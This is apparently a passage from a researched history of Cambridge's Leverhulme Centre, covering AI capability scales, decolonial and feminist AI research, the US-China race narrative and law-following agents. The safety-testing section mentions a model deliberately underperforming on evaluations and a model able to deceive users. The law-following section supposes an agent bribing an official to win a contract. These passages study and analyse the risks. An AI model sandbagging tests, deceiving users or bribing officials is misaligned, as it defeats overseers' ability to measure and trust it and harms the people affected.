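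They compared it with two predictors that used the wording of the questions. One was a language model they had trained for the purpose, and the other used averages of numbers representing the words. The table shows how often each predictor would rate a question that the model being tested got right above one that it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Where the new questions came from | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word averages |
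|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the trained language model at distinguishing successes from failures, but once the questions had ratings, they needed only about four seconds of computing per model, compared with some 300 hours for the language model. The ratings did better on unfamiliar benchmarks, which are closer to the new work users give a model. Their estimates of the chance of success were also more accurate there, with an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the language model.

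The ratings also showed that a civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning made considerable demands on most of the other abilities too. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports the conclusion that both sides in the dispute over whether language models can reason are partly right, because some reasoning tests require far more reasoning than others.

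GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested. It was the most predictable of them, but probably not because its own ratings suited it, since it was also the most predictable when using the two predictors that ignored the ratings. Its ratings also agreed well with those of five people, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The selection of questions is a more serious limitation. Zhou and colleagues used only questions with an objectively correct answer and dropped about 27 percent of their collection, mostly because of doubts about the questions or the grading. This made the results cleaner, but people often ask language models vague questions with no agreed answer, and the method may predict performance on those less well.

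The predictions also got worse for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers and is the kind of model that matters most for the future. Its prediction score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult questions, and plan to extend the scales to level 10. The extension has become more urgent since the preprint, because the 15 models it tested all date from early 2025 or before.

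Other researchers have begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the 18 to choose a smaller set of questions, so that testing a model costs less. This is an early sign that the scales are useful outside the original team, but it is not an independent check of the team's predictions.

### The newest work and its funders

The research has become less closely linked to animals. The *ADELE technical blog*, named after the set of rated questions, presents the scales as measures of capabilities that humans, animals and machines may all have to some extent. But the questions are written, so animals cannot answer them, and Zhou and colleagues had people check the ratings but did not measure those people's abilities. For now, the scales are used to compare language models with one another.

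In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a different way to measure progress towards AGI. Burnell, whom the Centre lists as an associate fellow, was one of its two authors. According to @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026), it divides intelligence into ten cognitive abilities and compares AI systems with a representative sample of adults on each. A result such as "better than most adults" is easier to understand than level 4 on one of Zhou's scales. But it still uses people as the standard, which the programme set out to question.

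Hernández-Orallo and colleagues from Cambridge, Google DeepMind and elsewhere did question it in *Science* in August 2026. As Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA* reports, they argued that the preoccupation with whether AI has reached human level repeats the logic of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people mistake it for a human. They made three proposals for evaluation:

- describe what each system can do and how it tends to behave, without treating people as the model;
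- study how human thinking changes when people work with AI;
- use simulations to estimate a system's benefits and harms to society before anyone deploys it.

They offered the last of these as an alternative to checking whether AI is aligned with human values. However, judging whether society would be better off also requires deciding whose values count.

Outside funders have supported the programme. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a project on measuring the capabilities of AI systems from 2021 to 2023. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Creative intelligence* describes a project on creativity in animals and machines that built on Halina's work. A Microsoft grant programme supported the work on general scales, according to Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*. As of July 2026, Open Philanthropy, which had also funded FHI, was funding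 a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, and Hernández-Orallo had a new project, AgentGuard, with Microsoft Research Asia.

Most of this money was for evaluating AI, which is useful to defence agencies and technology companies that need to know when a system will fail. Microsoft researchers helped write the paper on general scales, and the company sells access to some of the models tested in it. There is no sign that this affected the results, and the team made its tools public so that others could check the results.

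Cambridge Judge Business School says the University of Cambridge led work on the paper, while Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits Microsoft researchers working with Princeton and Valencia. Seven of the preprint's 25 authors, including Zhou and Hernández-Orallo, gave the Centre as an affiliation. By that measure, the Centre contributed much more to it than to the 2018 report on malicious use.

### The bearing on safety testing

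The programme had links with research on long-term risk well before language models became its main subject. In 2020 Hernández-Orallo wrote about AI safety with Jess Whittlestone, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. A year later he and colleagues including Loe and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a way to measure how general an intelligence is. He also signed public statements on the risks of AI, including the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. He now sits on the scientific panel of the European Union's AI Office.

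The newer methods could help with safety testing, where developers and governments want to know what a system can do before it is released. Zhou and colleagues complain that people who test for dangerous capabilities refer to levels of capability that nobody has properly defined or put on a scale. A common scale would let testers check whether a model's abilities come close to the demands of a task such as planning a cyberattack. However, nobody has yet shown that the method can predict success at dangerous tasks, which may require abilities near the top of the scales, where the method has the fewest questions.

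What a system can do also differs from what it tends to do. A model may be able to deceive its users but never do so. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the 2025 paper's secondary authors, expresses the hope of extending the scales to such tendencies, which it calls propensities, and using them in tests of alignment and control. The 2025 paper invites others to do this but does not attempt it.

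Motivation is a related problem. The Animal-AI tests began with food in plain view to check that a program would go for it, since a failure means little if the subject is not trying to get the reward. The scales have no similar check. A wrong answer is scored as a sign of limited ability, which would be a dangerous mistake if a model did badly on purpose.

This makes the programme hard to place in an account of the Centre's drift towards ethics and culture. Its methods come from psychology and computer science, and most of the systems it tests are already in use, so it counts as near-term work by Prunkl and Whittlestone's measure of capabilities. Yet it has moved closer to risk research since 2016, when a better assessment of AGI's risks was only a distant aim. It also outlasted the early projects on value alignment and horizon scanning. Much of the work on evaluation, the part of technical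 safety research closest to the programme's subject, took place in Cambridge, unlike the technical work on alignment.

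## Gender, race and decolonial research, 2018–2026

The Centre's research on gender, race and empire grew out of its work on stories, in the AI: Narratives and Justice programme. By August 2020 Kanta Dihal was leading the Decolonising AI initiative, according to the University of Cambridge. Stephen Cave had already published an essay on intelligence as a justification for domination in 2017, the year after the Centre opened.

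### Two terms applied to AI

A decolonial approach begins from the claim that the institutions and habits of thought created by colonial rule outlasted the empires. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) describe decolonising AI as breaking down systems of oppression that arose with colonialism and that AI may now make worse.

Suppose a company in California builds a medical chatbot, pays people in Kenya low wages to label the training data, and tests early versions in a country with weak health regulation. Even if engineers found no racial bias in the finished product, a decolonial critic would still ask who chose the problem, who did the low-paid work and whose patients were exposed to early mistakes. Royer (2020), in *Research summary*, gives data labelling and the testing of systems in poorer countries as examples when describing an early proposal for decolonial AI. Stanford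 HAI, an American university institute for AI research, is more concerned with who chooses the problems. When Western-educated engineers and Silicon Valley investors decide which systems to build, people elsewhere have to live with systems designed without regard to their aims.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists *cognitive justice* among the programme's concerns. The term, which the Indian scholar Shiv Visvanathan introduced in the 1990s, refers to the principle that different ways of knowing deserve a place alongside one another. Times Higher Education's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026) offers an example in Mbuya Nehanda, a Zimbabwean spirit medium who became a symbol of resistance to colonial rule. People in many communities believe that spirits act in everyday life, but European colonisers did not count this belief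 as knowledge.

A language model trained mostly on European and American texts might describe Nehanda only as a figure of folklore. Cognitive justice would require it to also include how the communities who revere her explain who she is. It would not obviously require the model to treat every belief as true, since a model that gives advice on malaria should still recommend drugs that work. The difficult part of the idea is deciding how far respecting a way of knowing requires agreeing with it.

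### Intelligence as a reason to rule

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) asked what people have used the concept of intelligence for, rather than the usual question of what intelligence is. He treated intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "cruel", which describes an action and condemns it.

Aristotle held that people with more reason should rule those with less, and used this to defend slavery and men's authority over women. For most of the next two thousand years the argument mattered less, because Christian societies valued piety more highly and rulers claimed a divine or inherited right. European powers revived it in the seventeenth century to justify conquest and enslavement. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", argued that mental ability was hereditary and that the poor should be discouraged from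 having children.

In France in 1905, Alfred Binet designed the first test resembling a modern IQ test to find children who needed special education. American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking people, and during the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results to rank races by intelligence, and his work contributed to stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences had no basis.

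Cave then suggested five ways in which this history might still affect AI.

| Subject | Cave's suggestion | What he bases it on |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about AI | Prominent scientists overrate intelligence by crediting it with everything civilisation offers | A 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two others, and the open letter of 2015 |
| Who works in technology | A cult of brilliance keeps out women and Black people | Studies of academic disciplines and of workplaces that call themselves meritocratic |
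| Climate change | People hope AI will master nature and put off changing how they consume | Statements by AI leaders, read alongside philosophical criticism of technology |
| Jobs | Lawyers and other professionals get too much of the concern | Books and headlines about AI, and research on whom automated systems harm |
| Superintelligence | People who are used to ranking by intelligence fear that a more intelligent machine will enslave them | The history itself, and stories of rebellious machines |

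The suggestion about who works in technology has the best support. A 2015 study found that disciplines whose members emphasise brilliance have fewer women and African Americans. But the study covered academic disciplines, not the technology workforce, and Cave only hypothesised that AI researchers' public praise of intelligence makes exclusion worse.

He also has good grounds for disputing the claim that everything civilisation offers is a product of intelligence. Civilisation also depends on hard work, cooperation and moral virtue, unless "intelligence" means all human talents. He was criticising people close to the Centre, including Hawking and Russell.

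The other three suggestions depend more on Cave's stated assumption that the history still influences what people believe. He cites studies in which students and teachers unconsciously associated race with intelligence. These studies show that the association persists, but not that it affects what people expect of machines.

Cave took no position on the science of general intelligence and did not want people to stop using the word "intelligence". His argument is therefore compatible with the Centre's Kinds of Intelligence research, which continued to measure abilities but moved away from a single score.

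### Why imagined machines are white

In their paper on whiteness, Cave and Dihal apply the same history to pictures, voices and films. They argue that people mostly portray AI as white in colour, ethnicity or both.

They first had to establish that people can see a machine as having a race. In one experiment, researchers coloured pictures of a small humanoid robot to match the skin of Black and white people and asked participants what race it was. Depending on the version, between 53 and 70 percent named the race that the colour suggested, and 7 to 20 percent said the question did not apply. In a study of online comments about three female androids, the Black and East Asian ones received more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the white one. In another study, people playing a video game in which they had to shoot only armed targets showed a similar racial bias towards robots and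 humans.

The evidence that most AI is presented as white is less systematic. It includes the white plastic of common research robots, the standard middle-class English of chatbots and a list of well-known films. Cave and Dihal also ran two Google image searches on 13 April 2020, using a browser that kept their location and search history from affecting the results. For "artificial intelligence", many of the top pictures were abstract, but two showed human hands and two showed humanoid robots, all of them white. The search for "artificial intelligence robot" gave a clearer result, but they did not report a count.

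They offer three explanations. The first is that white designers and film-makers treat whiteness as the default and do not notice it. They consider this insufficient because the same industries often made aliens non-white, such as Ming the Merciless, the East Asian-looking tyrant in *Flash Gordon*. Their second explanation is that Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with white people, so someone who imagines a machine with these qualities imagines a white one. The third is that white robot servants allow a fantasy of leisure in which people of colour are absent even as servants.

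Aliens are an imperfect comparison, since Superman is an alien and white. A better test would compare the AI characters in a large set of films with the human characters in those films. If nearly all the humans are white too, the whiteness of the machines may need no special explanation. The third explanation is the hardest to test, because it concerns a wish that few film-makers would admit to.

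*Ex Machina*, one of the paper's main examples, also complicates the argument. The robot Ava is played by a white actress, but several earlier robots are not, and the actor who plays their inventor was born in Guatemala. Cave and Dihal later answered such criticism by distinguishing variety from diversity. They argued that white machines can be heroes, killers or companions, while non-white machines get a narrow range of stereotyped parts. In *Ex Machina*, the Japanese-looking robot Kyoko is a silent servant, and the Black robot has no head. A robot played by a Mongolian actress fits this pattern less well, because she demands her freedom and smashes her own hands against the glass of her cell.

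Cave and Dihal replied to Park's *More than Skin Deep* (2021), which called for more attention to gender and to the many different "scripts" for white machines. They agreed that casting more actors of colour would not be enough, and took up a dilemma that the philosopher Robert Sparrow had described. If robots that take orders remain white, people of colour stay out of the imagined future, but if designers make these robots Black or brown, they repeat an old association between race and servitude. A designer could avoid humanlike features, although these often help users trust a machine. A film-maker could criticise the stereotype openly or cast actors of colour as powerful AI.

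Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objects more bluntly that AI is in essence the automation of mathematics and logic and has nothing to do with white oppression. This mostly fails as a reply to Cave and Dihal, who were writing about how AI is portrayed rather than how it works. It is a stronger objection to the claim that AI systems themselves carry on colonial practices.

### Adams on whether AI can be decolonised

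Rachel Adams, now the Centre's Executive Director, makes that stronger claim. In 2021, writing from South Africa, she asked whether AI could be decolonised at all. Her two main criticisms were that AI ethics can itself be a colonial way of thinking, and that AI sorts people in ways that continue older racial divisions.

South African history helps explain the second criticism. Under colonialism and apartheid, the authorities used biometric tools, which identify people by their bodies, to monitor Africans' movements. The state decided whose fingerprints to collect and how to use them, even if, as the writer in Quillette might say, the mathematics of matching two fingerprints is politically neutral. The same reasoning applies to facial recognition, which has misidentified Black women especially often. Engineers can reduce the errors, but if the police use the system mainly to watch Black neighbourhoods,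 greater accuracy makes that surveillance more effective.

Adams's criticism of ethics is more awkward for the Centre, since AI ethics is a large part of what it does. People who write lists of ethical principles usually claim that the principles apply everywhere. If these writers come mostly from wealthy countries, other countries may have to accept priorities they had no part in choosing. However, a principle from a narrow group can still be right. For example, people in both Johannesburg and Cambridge may have good reason to object to a secret algorithm that denies them a loan.

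By 2022 Adams was an associate fellow of the Centre and was directing research on AI policy in Africa, according to Research ICT Africa's *Decolonising AI* (2022). Her book *The New Empire of AI* followed in 2025. According to *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), from the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, the book's conclusion is that colonisation, industrialisation and globalisation made a world that serves a few people to the detriment of many, and that AI will entrench this on its current course.

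This summary is sympathetic, since EthicsLab shares the aim of dismantling empire. The forecast is more testable than much of the work on whiteness, because researchers can measure whether gaps in income, skills and access to computing grow. A widening gap would not by itself show that colonial history was the cause. AI could also narrow some gaps, for instance by giving medical advice to a clinic that has no specialist. Adams co-led the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*, so she evidently does not think that poorer countries should reject the technology.

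### AI scientists in a century of film

Cave and several colleagues took a more quantitative approach to gender in *Who makes AI* (2023), which examined the 142 most influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020. They expected women to be underrepresented among the AI researchers on screen. Eighty-six of the films showed at least one AI researcher, for a total of 116. Nine of these researchers, including an emoji named Smiler in *The Emoji Movie*, were women, or 8 percent.

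The University of Cambridge counts eight women among the films' AI creators and compares this with the current AI workforce, which is 78 percent male. If the films had matched the workforce, they would have had about 26 women. But this compares a hundred years of cinema with one recent employment figure. The first major film with a female AI creator was the comedy *Austin Powers* in 1997, so all the women appeared in the last quarter of the period. A comparison limited to recent films would be fairer and probably show a smaller gap.

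None of the 142 films had a woman as its only director, and the university suggests that this may be linked to the lack of women on screen. That is plausible, but the sample included no films directed solely by women for comparison.

The researchers are more broadly concerned that these films affect who goes into AI. They argue that *Iron Man* and *Ex Machina* encourage people to think of AI as the work of lone male geniuses. The Public Understanding of Science blog's *Who makes AI* (2023) cites a survey of 1,000 women in which 18 percent gave "perceptions" as the main reason women are put off working in technology. Most gave other reasons, and perceptions can also come from school, family or colleagues. The study gives good evidence of what the films contain but did not measure their effect on anyone's career.

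### What recruitment companies promise

In *Does AI Debias Recruitment* (2022), Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth, who now publishes as Kerry McInerney, turned from films to products already on sale. They examined how three companies advertised software that assesses job applicants. Retorio and myInterview analysed video interviews, while HireVue had stopped using AI on video but still analysed what candidates said.

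The companies' websites had 599, 97 and 579 pages respectively. Drage and Mackereth searched these pages and nine white papers for the words "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender". They then studied how the passages they found used those words, and identified four main claims.

| What the companies claimed | What Drage and Mackereth answered |
|---|---|
| The software removes bias by ignoring race and gender | Race and gender are systems of power that affect how employers see a candidate, so a company can't delete them like items of data |
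| Less bias will lead to a more diverse workforce | Software doesn't fix harassment, unfair pay or a hostile workplace, and it may give employers an excuse not to |
| A candidate's appearance and speech reveal character | People express the same trait differently, and the method recalls the racist pseudoscience of reading character from faces |
| The software identifies the ideal candidate | It helps to create that ideal by linking certain words and bodies with desirable traits |

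The answer to the first claim is that removing a label such as ethnicity does not remove the differences in upbringing and treatment that go with it. Suppose two applicants are equally confident, but one comes from a family that taught her not to praise herself to strangers. Software can still give her a lower score for confidence, even if it never receives her ethnicity.

But not all the companies relied on removing labels. Retorio said it compared average personality scores across groups and would adjust its data if it found significant differences. This requires knowing people's race and gender, at least during testing. Drage and Mackereth treat the procedure as another attempt to erase difference, whereas many engineers would regard it as a basic fairness check. The check is still limited, because two groups can have the same average score even if the scores don't measure personality.

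Most of the evidence that some scores mean very little comes from other people's tests. Journalists in Munich found that Retorio's personality scores changed with what an applicant wore, and others found that myInterview's scores changed with the language of the interview. Euan Ong, one of the Cambridge students who built a simplified tool of this type, explained in AIhub's *Studying AI recruitment tools* (2022) that such tools often pick up false connections between personality and features such as image brightness.

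The paper examines advertisements for AI hiring tools because the algorithms were mostly secret, and it explicitly leaves discriminatory outcomes to other researchers. Despite its title, it therefore does not test whether AI makes hiring less biased. The companies were chosen partly because of their bad press, although five of ten other tools examined came with similar promises and no evidence. According to the paper, AI may help some employers recruit more diverse staff. Drage was less cautious in public, telling the University of Cambridge that some vendors were selling "snake oil". That is a fair description of a personality test whose results depend on the lighting, but a study of marketing can't show how common such products are. Researchers need audits for that, like the British one mentioned in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, which found several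 fairness problems in recruitment software.

### Feminist AI and advice for practitioners

The recruitment study belongs to a larger body of feminist research at the Centre. The researchers study both how few women work in AI and what ideas about bodies, work and power go into the systems. Drage and McInerney lead several of the projects, according to *Rethinking Desirable AI*. These include the academic collection *Feminist AI* (2023) and *The Good Robot*, a podcast that became a book in 2024. Guests on the podcast talk about what good technology is, whether it is possible and how feminism could help. In his episode, Cave discussed how racist and colonial ideas entered the concepts of artificiality and intelligence.

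The same page lists the projects of Desirable Digitalisation, a collaboration between the universities of Cambridge and Bonn, funded by the German foundation Stiftung Mercator. Some are historical. Apolline Taillandier studies how engineers and teachers in the United States, Britain and France drew on feminist ethics in computer projects from the 1960s onwards, including Logo, a programming language for children. Others concern current products, such as Aisha Sobey's research on how apps and generative AI treat fat people. In April 2023 the two universities held a three-day conference on intercultural approaches to AI ethics at Jesus College, Cambridge.

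As part of Desirable Digitalisation, Drage leads work on a toolkit for developers whose products count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, a category that in the draft law included hiring software. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, these developers have to produce extensive documents on risk management, data and conformity with the law. The toolkit is meant to guide them through this step by step and raise questions of justice along the way.

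Tomasz Hollanek and colleagues produced the *AI & Responsible Journalism Toolkit* for journalists, public relations staff and researchers. According to *Resources*, it is meant to help them explain AI's risks and benefits without repeating misleading stories. The toolkit puts the earlier narratives research to practical use.

Hollanek has doubts about toolkits. In another project he compares a range of them, from technology companies' guidelines to feminist cards for generating ideas, and asks whether ethics can be put into a kit at all. A developer could complete every step of a checklist for a product that nobody should build. Developers do have a reason to use the toolkit for the AI Act, because they must do the paperwork anyway.

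### How far the word "colonial" stretches

Critics can object that calling AI colonial uses the word too broadly. In its narrow sense, colonialism means taking control of another country or people, often by occupying it, and exploiting it economically. A technology company that sells a chatbot abroad does not govern or occupy the country, and its customers can usually refuse to buy.

Data & Society's *Tech Colonialism Today* starts from a similar definition but rejects it as too narrow to cover all the effects in colonial relationships. On this view, colonialism also survives in relations between people, land and technology. Stanford HAI goes further and calls the concentration of AI skill and capital essentially "economic colonialism in a new guise".

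The broader meaning of "colonial" is more convincing when a practice has a traceable colonial history, as biometric monitoring does in South Africa. The word then identifies a cause, which "unfair" does not, and suggests where else to look for the same harm. If the complaint is only that a few rich companies make the decisions, calling it a monopoly may explain as much with less dispute. Some poor regions that empires exploited and some that they didn't now depend on the same few AI suppliers. Comparing them could show whether colonial history makes a difference of its own.

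A more practical complaint is that the approach gives engineers little to act on. An engineer can correct a data set that has too few Black faces, but cannot quickly break down a system of oppression. Stanford HAI answers that better data is not enough, and that people should also change who defines the problems and who decides which solutions to fund. Governments, investors and universities can act on this more than engineers can. Adams's notes on language are closer to an engineer's work, as she values data scientists' efforts to make AI work in African languages. The advice on robots' appearance and the AI Act toolkit are also specific enough to use.

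### Existential risk and the charge of distraction

In his paper on intelligence, Cave explains why certain people worry about advanced AI. He quotes Kate Crawford's observation that the loudest voices on superintelligence belong to "affluent white men". He argues that such men have long justified their position by claiming superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose from a more intelligent machine. People already oppressed in the name of superiority might be less concerned. Like the other researchers, Cave offers no technical argument that advanced AI would be safe.

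Cave's explanation may account for whose warnings reach the newspapers, but it doesn't account well for who is worried. In the British survey of hopes and fears, 45 percent of respondents were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people. The explanation also fits a fear of losing status much better than a fear of dying, since human extinction would kill everyone and wealthy men would not have the most to lose.

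Cave also made the separate charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, though less directly than Crawford had in 2016. He wrote that people's concern was misdirected, giving the example that unemployed lawyers got more attention than migrants, minorities and the poor, whom automated systems are more likely to harm. He and Dihal added that portraying AI as white could centre the debate on what middle-class white men stand to gain or lose. Both papers criticise whose risks get attention, but neither calls for an end to research on existential risk.

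Researchers who study long-term risk usually answer that a danger can deserve attention before it is close, especially if the harm would be immense and preparing for it would take a long time. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made the first part of this reply to Oren Etzioni. Cave himself and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued for a bridge between the two kinds of work, and their case offers a second answer, that each can help the other. These answers address the complaint that advanced AI is too remote to study, but they don't settle the dispute over resources, because research on a well-founded worry can still take money from an equally good cause.

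Silva and Oduro's counts of conference papers show that ethics research kept growing as safety research expanded, though it might have grown more without the competition.

A single project can also address both concerns. McInerney's research on what she calls "Yellow Techno-Peril" examines how older forms of anti-Asian racism return in talk of an AI race between the United States and China. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned that the same talk could lead developers to neglect safety. An official who stopped describing China as a faceless rival would be following both McInerney's advice and theirs.

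## Long-term risk research shared with the existential risk centre, to 2026

Kerry McInerney co-chairs the Centre's project on the global politics of AI with Haydn Belfield, who works on AI risk. The project is part of both AI: Narratives and Justice and AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme that CFI runs with CSER. AI:FAR has been the Centre's main programme for research on long-term risk since about 2020. Its director is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sean O'hEigeartaigh*.

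### How the programme began

AI:FAR seems to have started in about 2020, though neither centre's description of it gives a date. AI:FAR's *Research themes* includes screenshots whose file names are dated 20 November 2020, next to news of that year's papers and events. The Centre's first phase was ending at about the same time, as were the two original projects that dealt most directly with long-term risk, on value alignment and horizon scanning.

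AI:FAR's list of publications, *Academic papers*, goes back to 2018, but staff probably added the earliest entries later. For example, it credits "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" partly to "CSER/AI:FAR researchers", although the report itself does not list AI:FAR among its authors' affiliations. The list also includes the Nuffield Foundation roadmap and other papers on AI ethics, so the programme treated ethics as part of its own work.

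The University of Cambridge gives AI:FAR three aims:

- to understand which developments in AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects on society;
- to recommend ways to improve those effects and reduce the risks today;
- to work with governments, companies and civil society to put the recommendations into practice.

On Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales, the first aim covers problems whose effects could be large or lasting, however advanced the AI is. Researchers could therefore study ordinary systems if the consequences might be serious. In 2020 Asaf Tzachor, Jess Whittlestone and others wrote about the ethical problems of introducing AI quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. The programme also examined AI in agriculture.

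The emphasis later moved towards more capable systems. *Safety, security and risk*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's undated description of one of AI:FAR's projects, says that many of AI's most transformative effects are still "decades in the future" and that present work is worthwhile partly because it can establish safety practices early. AI:FAR now describes its work as "heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose systems and the organisations developing them. The shift did not require new aims, because the technology had moved closer to what the programme's founders had in mind.

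### Who worked on it and who paid

In September 2025 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence listed 14 people in its *AI: Futures and responsibility* programme, but the list is a poor guide to the programme's size. It included Whittlestone, who had left in 2021, and McInerney, Eleanor Drage and Apolline Taillandier, who are better known for feminist research. It omitted Shahar Avin, whose post was at CSER, although he had co-written more than a dozen of the programme's papers.

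Judging by titles and publications, the core group was much smaller. It included Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin, Belfield, John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo. Burden and Hernández-Orallo also worked on measuring intelligence.

Neither AI:FAR's site nor the Centre's page about it names a funder. The core grant probably paid for some of the CFI staff, since it was the Centre's main source of money when the programme began. Some people on the list also had other support. Beryl Pong held a fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, and Taillandier had a joint post with the University of Bonn. Without a published budget, nobody outside the centres can tell whether the end of the core grant threatened AI:FAR more than the Centre's other programmes.

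### Early warnings of progress

In "Canaries in Technology Mines" (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a method for finding milestones in AI research that could warn people that a breakthrough with large effects on society was close. The title refers to the birds that miners took underground because bad air would harm them before it harmed people.

A useful milestone is one that makes several other things possible. Suppose researchers expect that an AI system would have to be able to plan over several weeks before it could run a laboratory, manage a company or carry out a long cyberattack. Progress in planning would then be a better warning than success at any one of those tasks, and a government that watched for it would have time to prepare.

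The method works only if people know which abilities depend on which, and they have been wrong before. Many once thought that a machine would need something close to human intelligence to beat the best chess players, but a specialised program did it in 1997. "Canaries in Technology Mines" won the best paper award at a workshop that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-organised.

The programme also used role play to explore possible futures. Avin and his co-authors described the approach in 2020 and in 2024 published lessons from simulations of an AI race.

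### Who benefits from a race with China

The supposed AI race between the United States and China became one of the programme's most persistent subjects. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the rhetoric of a race in 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and others then looked for points of agreement between the regions that lead in AI. In 2022 Belfield and Christian Ruhl told policymakers to beware of claims about new arms races.

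In "When the chips are down", a preprint of 28 April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors asked who had promoted the idea of a race and what those people wanted. They traced the idea through advertisements, testimony to Congress, lobbying and government reports, and compared it with China's published plans. One co-author, a journalist, set out much of the argument in Transformer.

| Year | Who invoked competition with China | What they wanted |
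|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, before the Senate | Fewer restrictions on innovation, including facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | More federal spending and tighter export controls |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in advice to the Trump administration | Faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data |

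These examples show that the argument was useful to people with very different aims. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while officials under President Trump used it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible. Because the same argument led to nearly opposite policies, it cannot by itself explain either one. There is much better evidence that companies repeated the argument to get what they wanted than that it changed what governments did. The Centre's research on fiction has the same weakness.

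Some of the criticism applies to people close to the authors. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at FHI, among the officials whose work led to the export controls. Open Philanthropy, which used to fund FHI, also funded two of the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

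The article reports that the Chinese government's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In the opinion article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's longer-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

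This is good evidence about China's stated policy but weaker evidence about its ambitions, since a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. The companies' lower spending could also be partly a result of American export controls, which limit the chips they can buy, so it does not necessarily mean they don't want to race.

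Ó hÉigeartaigh worries most that the story will become self-fulfilling. Transformer gives one small example of how this might happen. In 2025 the United States published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made life harder for those in China who wanted safety rules.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the preprint as evidence that the race narrative has taken hold. They agree that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but their case against racing depends less on this. They argue that a race could start a war, let a rival win or leave people unable to control the machines they had built. These dangers would become more urgent if China did begin to race, even though the race could then no longer be called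 a fiction.

### AI agents that obey the law

The Centre's other recent work on advanced AI includes two workshops on law-following AI, in August 2025 and June 2026. They concerned AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for a user with some independence. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

For example, a company might tell its agent to win a government contract, and the agent might work out that bribing an official is the surest way. An agent that only tries to do what the company wants would stop if it judged that the company would object, while a law-following agent would stop in any case.

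The idea is partly a response to the value alignment problem, one of the Centre's first subjects. Giving an agent moral limits that its user can't override raises the question of whose morality to use. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that law is a better source of limits because legislatures can make it democratically, recognised texts set it out fairly precisely, and courts can settle disagreements about it.

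They think the case is strongest for agents that work for governments. A human official may refuse an unlawful order because she fears prison or has a conscience, but an agent has neither reason to refuse unless its designers provide a substitute. Suing a government afterwards is often difficult. Participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed more about private companies, since some thought ordinary liability for damage could give companies enough reason to behave.

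The workshop also produced several objections:

- People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and an agent that never bent a rule could make rarely enforced laws much harsher than legislators intended.
- Designers would have to decide whether an agent should follow a law's exact words or its purpose.
- An agent that had learned to associate men with violent crime might refuse a man's request but grant the same one to a woman, and so break discrimination law while trying to prevent crime.

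Researchers on algorithmic bias would recognise the third objection. A more basic problem is that some laws are unjust, so an agent that obeyed every law of a dictatorship would serve the dictator. The question of which laws agents should follow was on the agenda for 2026, according to LawAI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026*.

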